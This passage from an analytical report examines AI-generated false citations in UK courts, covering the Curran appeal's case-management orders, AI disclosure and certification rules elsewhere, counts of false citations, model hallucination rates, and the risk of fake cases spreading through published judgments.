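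Tribunals could resolve much of the disagreement by treating compensation and punishment separately. It is fair for a litigant to pay for an opponent's wasted search, even after an honest mistake, if the litigant could reasonably have looked for the case first. A finding of contempt against a lay person should normally require that they ignored a clear warning. On this approach, Gunnarsson could have been ordered to pay for a few hours of HMRC's time, and Rafique would risk contempt only if he cited false cases again after Bailey's decision. The amounts would need to stay close to the actual cost of the search, because a bill for several thousand pounds can hurt a person on a low income more than a fine would.

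## The Curran appeal and the orders a court can make in advance

Courts make expenses orders and contempt findings after a false citation has already wasted someone's time, but a sheriff can also act earlier. The Sheriff Appeal Court's *Curran v Sinclair and McIntosh* (2026), dated 7 July, lists orders for controlling litigants who take up too much court time, one of which would make it hard to cite an invented case. Sheriff Principal Aisha Anwar wrote the opinion and sat with two other judges, including Ross, although Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff Appeal Court criticises ‘unacceptably’ excessive latitude afforded to disruptive litigant* names only Anwar.

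### Five years of procedure

In 2018 a court convicted Carolann Curran's daughter of stalking a former partner and his friend. Two years later Curran, who had no lawyer, sued them both. She said they had harassed her by making false reports to the police, and she sought a non-harassment order and £10,000 from each. The sheriff heard six days of evidence and rejected the claim in February 2025. He found that the reports were a reasonable way to prevent or detect crime, and that some were not about Curran. She appealed on 16 grounds and lost on all of them.

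By then the case had gone through about 30 procedural hearings, and the court had cancelled three sets of dates for hearing evidence. Curran's written case ran to 70 pages and her closing submissions to 150. Anwar called the action "little more than an extended squabble". She held Curran responsible for the waste but also blamed the court for indulging her. One sheriff had been in charge of the case from 2020 to 2023, and Anwar could not see what he had done to manage it.

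The judgment does not mention AI, and some of the excess predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Anwar thought the court had missed a chance to deal with the 70 pages as early as August 2021. Curran's appeal papers did allege "catastrophic misdirections", and Anwar complained of misused legal terms, but neither is good evidence that Curran used a chatbot. The judgment reports no invented authorities. The suspected fabrication was dashcam footage, which the sheriff regarded as a re-enactment.

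The case is still relevant to AI because it shows how much court time one determined person can take up without AI, and a chatbot now lets someone far less determined produce 150 pages in an afternoon.

### The orders in the post-script

Anwar ended with a post-script on what sheriffs can do about "litigants who cannot or will not limit their demand on resources". The power comes from the court's inherent jurisdiction to manage its own proceedings, so it does not depend on a specific rule. A sheriff can limit the length of written submissions and bar a litigant from citing any authority they have not "read, understood and lodged". The sheriff can also make further steps in the case conditional on the litigant paying expenses they already owe, once a court official has checked the bill.

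The other examples include narrowing the evidence, refusing to postpone hearings without strong reasons, and warning a litigant that an amendment is their last. Such a warning might have helped the bank in Jennings's appeal, where he tried to rewrite his case after both sides had filed their arguments.

The court made none of these orders in the appeal. A sheriff had tried one of them in December 2023, restricting the evidence to a handful of alleged incidents, but the hearing still took six days. This suggests a single order made three years into a case achieves little, which fits Anwar's view that the court should have taken control at the start.

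The post-script is obiter, since all 16 grounds had already failed. That matters less here than it does for Ross's warning to Bakshi about a litigant's duty, because sheriffs already had the power to manage their cases and Anwar was mainly encouraging them to use it. It is harder to say who the orders are for. Anwar was writing about people who exhaust the court's patience, and someone who files one bad document may not fit that description. But an order to lodge copies of cited cases is so mild that a sheriff could reasonably make it whenever a party without a lawyer plans to cite authorities.

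Anwar also noted that Curran had acted in several other cases as a lay representative, a non-lawyer who speaks for a party with the court's permission. She suggested that sheriffs consult the judgment before letting Curran do so again. Sheriffs could use the same power against a helper who keeps giving other people invented cases.

### An 11-page submission with two invented cases

Suppose a party litigant files 11 pages of repetitive argument, about the length of Bakshi's, and cites two cases that do not exist. The table shows what would happen if the sheriff had made each order beforehand.

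| Fault | Five-page limit | "Read, understood and lodged" | Payment of expenses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive argument | Mostly caught | Missed | Missed |
| Two invented cases | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A second round of the same after losing | Shortened | Invented cases caught | Caught if the litigant still owes expenses |

The page limit does not keep out the invented cases, because a citation takes up only one line. A chatbot can cut 11 pages to five in seconds and keep both invented citations. The shorter document would be quicker to read but no more reliable, and it might be slightly harder to check if the chatbot dropped its account of what each case decided.

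The order to read, understand and lodge authorities works better because litigants have to look for a copy of each judgment. If a judgment does not exist, they find out before the opponent or the court has spent any time on it. MacRitchie's similar order in Kirkcaldy came only after the landlords had cited their cases and obtained a hearing. The landlords responded by lodging invented extracts from legislation, so requiring copies does not rule out fabrication. A sheriff could prevent most of this by asking for a copy from an official website and the address of the page.

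"Understood" is harder to enforce than "lodged". A clerk can check whether a copy is in the file, but only questions at a hearing will show whether the litigant knows what the case decided. "Understood" also cannot require a lay person to understand a judgment as well as a solicitor would, because few party litigants could then cite anything. A fair test would be whether the litigant can say roughly what the court decided and why it helps them.

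A recent sheriff court hearing shows why this also matters when the cited case is real. Thorntons' *AI in Court*, an article by the law firm on the other side, describes a party litigant who typed each of the sheriff's questions into an AI agent, which he called his "adviser", and read the replies aloud. The agent cited a real case that seemed to support him. Neither the sheriff nor the firm's solicitor had a copy, but the solicitor happened to know the case and explained that it did not help. The article advertises the firm's advocacy, so it makes the litigant look foolish and the solicitor look good, but an opponent who did not know the case would have had no answer. An order to lodge authorities would have kept the case out or given the other side time to read it. A page limit would have made no difference, because the litigant was speaking.

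The order about expenses has no effect on the first 11 pages if the litigant owes nothing yet. If the pages are for an appeal, the litigant may already owe expenses for losing before the sheriff, and the order would then delay the good arguments along with the bad ones. It discourages people from continuing after they lose, whatever the quality of what they file next.

An advance order also makes a later breach easier to deal with. The sheriff can ignore an authority that nobody has lodged. A litigant who cites an unread case after being ordered not to has disobeyed the court, which is much closer to the Scottish definition of contempt than trusting a chatbot out of ignorance.

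### Rules that ask about AI directly

The Curran order applies to a case whether it came from a chatbot, a neighbour or a website. Some foreign courts instead require litigants to disclose their use of AI or to certify that they have checked the results. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, gives several examples.

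The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under a set heading. Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires filers, expressly including people without lawyers, to identify the AI tool, how they used it and which passages it produced, and to certify that they have verified every citation. In New South Wales, anyone who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify in the text that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued a practice note in May that applies to all court users and lets them prepare documents with AI if they comply with the note.

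Disclosure alone would do little about the two invented cases. The sheriff would know to read carefully, but not which citations are false, and a litigant might ignore the requirement or not know about it. Disclosure will also become less informative as AI spreads. The Civil Justice Council expects that it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used AI, because ordinary legal software increasingly includes it. If nearly every document has the same notice, judges will stop paying attention to it.

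Certification is better because it tells litigants to check. But a person who asks the chatbot whether its cases are real, and is confidently told that they are, may sign the certificate in good faith. Lodging a copy is a more reliable test because the court doesn't have to rely on the litigant's word that the cases exist.

### Rule-making in Scotland

As of early December 2026, Scotland appears to have no court rule or practice note on litigants' use of AI. In the June speech published by the Judiciary of Scotland, Lord Pentland, the Lord President and Scotland's most senior judge, described a "marked rise" in party litigants submitting AI-generated material. He also listed existing guidance on AI from governments, professional bodies, the judiciary in England and Wales, and the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service, but mentioned no rule for litigants. His list included the Faculty of Advocates,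 so the Faculty has presumably advised its members without publishing the advice.

The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service has a policy on its own AI projects, *Our Approach to the Development of Services Using Artificial Intelligence*, which Lord Pentland dates to April 2025. When he warned about bias in AI tools, he quoted the guidance for judges in England and Wales, which suggests that Scottish judges have no published guidance of their own. Scottish Legal News' *Courts and tribunals facing unprecedented demand warns Lord Pentland* reports that he spoke of carefully managing the use of AI at the opening of the legal year in September, but it mentions no new rule.

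The Scottish Civil Justice Council, which drafts the rules for the civil courts, would be the natural body to write one. Until it does, each sheriff has to decide whether to make an order like those in Curran, so the requirements for party litigants may differ from court to court.

### The proposals in England and Wales

England and Wales have got further, but mostly with rules for lawyers and witnesses. The Civil Justice Council left litigants in person out of its consultation, which opened in February 2026. It called regulating them "a particularly difficult challenge", because AI may improve their access to justice and no professional body oversees them. It thought a declaration might at least alert the court to possible errors, but reached no conclusion.

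Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* explains that the final report came out in October with 15 recommendations. The report calls for a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, since their evidence should be in their own words. Expert witnesses could use AI for this but would have to disclose it in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

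Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in written arguments or name the tools they used. They are already responsible for the contents, and the consultation paper raised the concern that naming a tool might seem to shift that responsibility onto it. This reasoning is sensible for lawyers but does not apply to someone like Bakshi, who has no regulator.

Many respondents to the consultation asked for guidance for litigants in person anyway, and the final report recommended considering it "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). England has only that recommendation so far, but if the council and the rule committee follow it up, Scotland may have something to copy.

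A page limit may come sooner. Sir Colin Birss chaired the working group and became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, on 1 November. He has suggested that litigants in person explain their case in about five pages and attach as many exhibits as they like. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports his argument that it is odd for the lower courts to have no page limits when the top courts already do. Birss said of the limit, "I propose to do it". Rose also mentions a litigant in person who had recently filed a 300-page skeleton argument. A limit would make such filings much easier to handle, but it has the same weakness as the limit in the worked example, and some of the excess might move into the exhibits.

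### Lord Reed and fighting fire with fire

Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested a different response in Glasgow on 20 May 2026. The Law Society of Scotland's *Courts could have to fight fire with fire as AI spreads* reports that he said AI was already causing a huge increase in the number of claims. He thought it "a good thing" in principle if AI helped people use their legal rights. But courts would have to cope with the extra work, and he suspected this would mean "fighting fire with fire", by building AI into how they handle cases or perhaps by diverting disputes to mediation and similar methods. Lord Pentland endorsed the remark two weeks later.

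Lord Reed was talking about workload and did not propose a tool for catching false citations, but that would be an obvious use of the idea. Software could search for every cited case as soon as a document arrives, though its accuracy would be limited by the database it searched. In Kirkcaldy it might well have labelled a real tribunal decision as fake, just as the tribunal's own staff did. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service has started instead with transcription, summaries, translation and help with online forms.

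### Access to justice and scarce court time

The main objection to the orders in Curran is that they make it harder for people without lawyers to be heard. They may lack the skill to shorten an argument or not know where to find a judgment, and a person with a good claim may be unable to pay an earlier award of expenses. Chatbots have helped some of these people. Birss said that litigants in person often explain their cases more clearly with AI and make more relevant points, and that many of them "would never see a real lawyer". Lord Pentland cited a survey for Consumer Scotland in which 37 per cent of adults were not confident of getting a good outcome across a range of legal problems.

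Writing for the Sheriff Appeal Court, Anwar answered that courts "operate at public expense and are under great pressure of business", and that too much patience with one litigant denies "swifter access to justice for other litigants". She described the orders as a way to balance access to justice against the interests of the parties, and said a court should "assist and direct" a litigant who has lost perspective. On that view, the three cancelled hearings in Curran's case also reduced access to justice for people who could have used those days.

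The other side may need protection too. A solicitor represented Christopher Sinclair, the former partner, before the sheriff, and had to prepare a document that was Curran's responsibility and respond to many motions. Sinclair represented himself in the appeal, and could say little about Curran's grounds because they were so defective.

This answer is convincing for page limits and the order to lodge authorities. Neither stops anyone from making a good argument, since a party litigant does not have to cite cases at all. The answer is much weaker for the order about expenses, which affects a poor litigant far more than a rich one. The sheriff had ordered Curran to pay Sinclair's expenses with a 100 per cent uplift, partly because of her conduct. Such a bill could end a poor person's case even if the rest of it was good, so sheriffs should reserve the expenses order for people who have already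 ignored the milder orders.

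## Counts of false citations in UK courts

How often sheriffs will need such orders depends on how common false citations are. No UK court appears to publish a count. The available figures come from a barrister, a group of investigative journalists and a researcher in Paris, who each count something different.

### Three counts and what they include

Lee's collection covers the whole UK and reached 100 entries on 28 October 2026. In February 2025 he knew of only two or three cases. It includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, as well as related false citations, and one judgment may account for more than one entry. Because there are 100 entries, each percentage in his provisional breakdown is also the number of entries.

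| Court or tribunal | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24% |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21% |
| High Court | 17% |
| Upper Tribunal | 16% |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7% |
| County Court | 5% |
| Family Court | 3% |
| Sheriff Appeal Court | 2% |
| Sheriff Court | 1% |
| First-tier Tribunal for Scotland (Tax Chamber) | 1% |
| Court of Appeal | 1% |
| Employment Appeal Tribunal | 1% |
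| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal | 1% |

The two Sheriff Appeal Court entries are presumably the Bakshi and Jennings appeals, and the sheriff court entry is presumably the Kirkcaldy rent case. Scotland has more cases than the four visible in the table, because employment tribunals also sit there and Lee's October additions included a Scottish decision.

Lee provisionally attributes 64 per cent of the entries to litigants in person, 18 per cent to lawyers or law-firm teams, and 18 per cent to other, mixed or unclear roles. He counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves as litigants in person, so Kumar, who defended himself before the disciplinary tribunal, would count as one.

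The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Guardian reported this on 26 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's count is broader than Lee's in that it is not limited to false citations. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. However, the count covers only one year and leaves out Scotland. It may also leave out tribunals, which supply most of Lee's entries.

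Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

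About two thirds of Charlotin's entries come from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, counted 1,492 out of 2,184 in mid-October. Charlotin told Robert that American court information is easier to get, so the high share does not show that Americans are more careless.

### What the totals leave out

These counts include only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the same limit in American cases as somewhat chilling.

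Many sheriff court decisions go unpublished, so a single sheriff court entry is poor evidence that false citations are rare there. The Kirkcaldy case is public because MacRitchie looked for the references and wrote a detailed note. If a letter citing an invented case persuaded a tenant to settle, no judge would see the citation.

The chance that a false citation is caught also depends on who reads it. A litigant in person often faces a lawyer who checks citations, while a busy judge may take a solicitor's citations on trust. If so, the counts overstate lay people's share of the errors.

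An entry also doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool as "Implied" and another 145 as "Unidentified". In those cases the court usually inferred AI use from the errors, or never learned which product the lawyer had used. The inference is sensible for a wholly invented case, but weaker for a wrong page number or a misquotation. *Legal Hallucination* reports that a citation checker found several errors in briefs that lawyers had filed in American state supreme courts before language models were available.

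Turning a count of 100 incidents into an error rate would also require knowing how many documents people prepared with AI, including the accurate ones. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates a rate for the United States by dividing about 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by about 955 documented hallucinations, which gives one for every 41,000 cases. This is reassuring but not very informative, because many of those cases presumably involved no AI and many would have ended without anyone making a legal argument. The count also includes only the errors that someone caught, as the article acknowledges.

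The missing denominator matters most for Lee's breakdown by role. The 64 per cent figure doesn't mean that people without lawyers are worse at using AI. As an invented example, suppose that all 100 incidents happened in one year, and that unrepresented people filed 16,000 documents prepared with AI while lawyers filed 3,000.

| Invented example | Unrepresented people | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents prepared with AI | 16,000 | 3,000 |
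| Incidents | 64 | 18 |
| Incidents per 1,000 documents | 4 | 6 |

Here unrepresented people cause most of the incidents, but lawyers make one and a half times as many errors per document. The table omits the 18 incidents with other or unclear roles. Even if unrepresented people had caused all of those, their rate would rise only to about 5.1 per 1,000, still below the lawyers' rate. But if lawyers had filed 9,000 documents instead of 3,000, their rate would be 2 per 1,000, lower than that of unrepresented people. Lee's percentages would be the same either way, and he warns that they do not establish which group makes more errors.

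Nobody seems close to producing an accurate count. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed the evidence on AI in British civil, family and administrative justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research. Sargeant notes that no formal process evaluates litigants' own use of chatbots. Courts could start by asking everyone who files a document whether they used AI, though many people would answer wrongly or not at all.

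### Whether better models are ending the problem

Lee wrote in October that false citations were still a significant issue in the UK and abroad, but Charlotin told Robert a month later that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace that would bring that quarter's total to about 200. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall.

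This fall will probably shrink as Charlotin adds older decisions. In late December 2025 the database listed an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 940 of its current entries date from before 2026, so Charlotin has added more than 200 of them since then, an increase of about a third. The counts for the later quarters of 2026 could rise in the same way.

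Lee's collection has a similar delay. Scottish Legal News reported Bakshi's appeal in July, but Lee added it only in October. His total rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 eight weeks later, but the 24 added incidents did not necessarily all happen in that period.

A real fall could also have causes other than better models. Lawyers may check more carefully now that courts have punished many of their colleagues, and judges may no longer mention every invented case.

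Tests of the models avoid these difficulties. The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, whose "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions that a model could not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

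The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly. A model with a rate of 59 per cent that answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly would guess wrongly on about 18 of the rest and decline to answer about 12. The gap between 4 and 59 per cent is striking for leading models released around the same time. It suggests that a very capable model may still guess often, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that the usual tests reward guessing.

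None of these figures measures legal citation. Someone preparing an appeal usually asks a chatbot for an argument with supporting cases, which is more likely to draw an answer from the model than a factual question is. A test of factual recall also cannot measure how often a model attaches the wrong holding to a real case, which was the problem with most of Rafique's citations.

*Legal Hallucination*, a study by Princeton researchers, tested legal citation in eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), the researchers say that free and low-cost models are probably not improving in legal contexts.

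This is the best evidence against Charlotin's explanation, but it stops a year ago and doesn't cover the models released in 2026. Both could also be right, because lawyers may be paying for better tools while people without lawyers use free ones. In that case, the problem would shrink among lawyers first. Sargeant's review is consistent with this. It reports that models built for legal work are more reliable on UK legal tasks than general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which litigants in person increasingly use.

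Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that search for sources before answering, according to a 2025 article cited by the UNC librarian. The models behind such systems have changed a great deal since then, so earlier studies of these tools are now mainly of historical interest.

The Princeton researchers also tested whether AI could check citations, as a court might if it took up Lord Reed's idea of fighting fire with fire. Their best system reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched case names, but struggled with wrong page references, misquotations and misdescribed judgments. If courts and lawyers adopt such software, wholly invented cases could become rare while false descriptions of real cases continue to get through, so the counts would fall faster than the actual number of errors.

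### Longer and weaker claims

Chatbots could add to the courts' work even without inventing cases, because they make long claims easy to write. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* describes a surge in lengthy, often meritless challenges, including landlord and tenant disputes, planning objections and court challenges to infrastructure projects. Property lawyers complain that these challenges overload the system, strain budgets and mix valid grievances with invented law.

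That mixture is especially bad for someone with a dispute like Bakshi's. A flat owner may have a sound objection to one item on a bill but bury it under ten pages of irrelevant or invented law. The factor's lawyer then has to answer all of it, and the sheriff may miss the objection.

Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, made a similar complaint to the Guardian. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that three pages from a lawyer turn into "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI". He thought these documents took up more of judges' time and undermined efforts to clear the backlog of cases.

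These are impressions, not measurements, from lawyers with an interest in the matter. Property lawyers often act for the landlords and developers facing these claims, who may well consider a claim meritless before a judge has considered it. Some of the new claims may come from people with good cases who would previously have given up.

Court statistics could help distinguish between these explanations. If AI mostly helps people bring weak claims, the number of claims should rise and the proportion that succeed should fall. The proportion should hold steady or rise if AI mostly helps people who had good claims but no lawyer. Courts would also need to record the length of the documents, since a 60-page explanation wastes time even when the claim is good.

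### Fake cases in published decisions

Lee's September article quotes a tribunal judge who refused to name suspected fake cases because the decision would go online. The judge was concerned that a language model might collect the decision, cite the fake cases in later answers and so "perpetuate the loop".

An Australian federal judge had already adopted a policy of redacting false citations for the same reason. Lee described the policy in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* when his UK count stood at 31, and at that point he had seen no sign of British courts doing the same. He argued that the question needed urgent attention, but admitted that the full citations had been very useful to people studying how these errors arise.

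The best-documented example of such a loop began in New York in June 2023. In *Mata v Avianca*, Judge Castel penalised two lawyers for citing invented cases and attached the text of one of them, *Varghese v China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling. Each page had a watermark with an instruction not to cite it. According to the UNC librarian, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, still copied in the full text and added links from its citations, which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added a warning.

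Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice on any judgment that discusses suspected hallucinations. By June 2026 Lexis had labelled 889 judgments and Westlaw 797. Only one other court had cited *Varghese* by then, and it did so to describe the danger of invented cases.

This suggests that editors can contain the problem once they know about it. But *Varghese* is probably the most famous fake case, so a lawyer would have been unusually likely to recognise it. The librarian also counted citations by courts, not answers from chatbots, and a chatbot may be trained on free copies of judgments that no editor has labelled.

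Withholding the names also has disadvantages. MacRitchie printed both tribunal references the Kirkcaldy landlords had cited, which let Skilling discover that one of the decisions was real. If MacRitchie had left them out, the tribunal's mistake would probably have gone unnoticed. Printing a fake case's name also helps the next litigant whose chatbot suggests it, because a search for the name may lead to the judgment that exposed it.

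Judges could print false citations as images, as the databases did with *Varghese*, but many AI systems can now read images. A warning beside each false citation would probably work better than one at the top of the judgment, because a search tool may copy only one paragraph.
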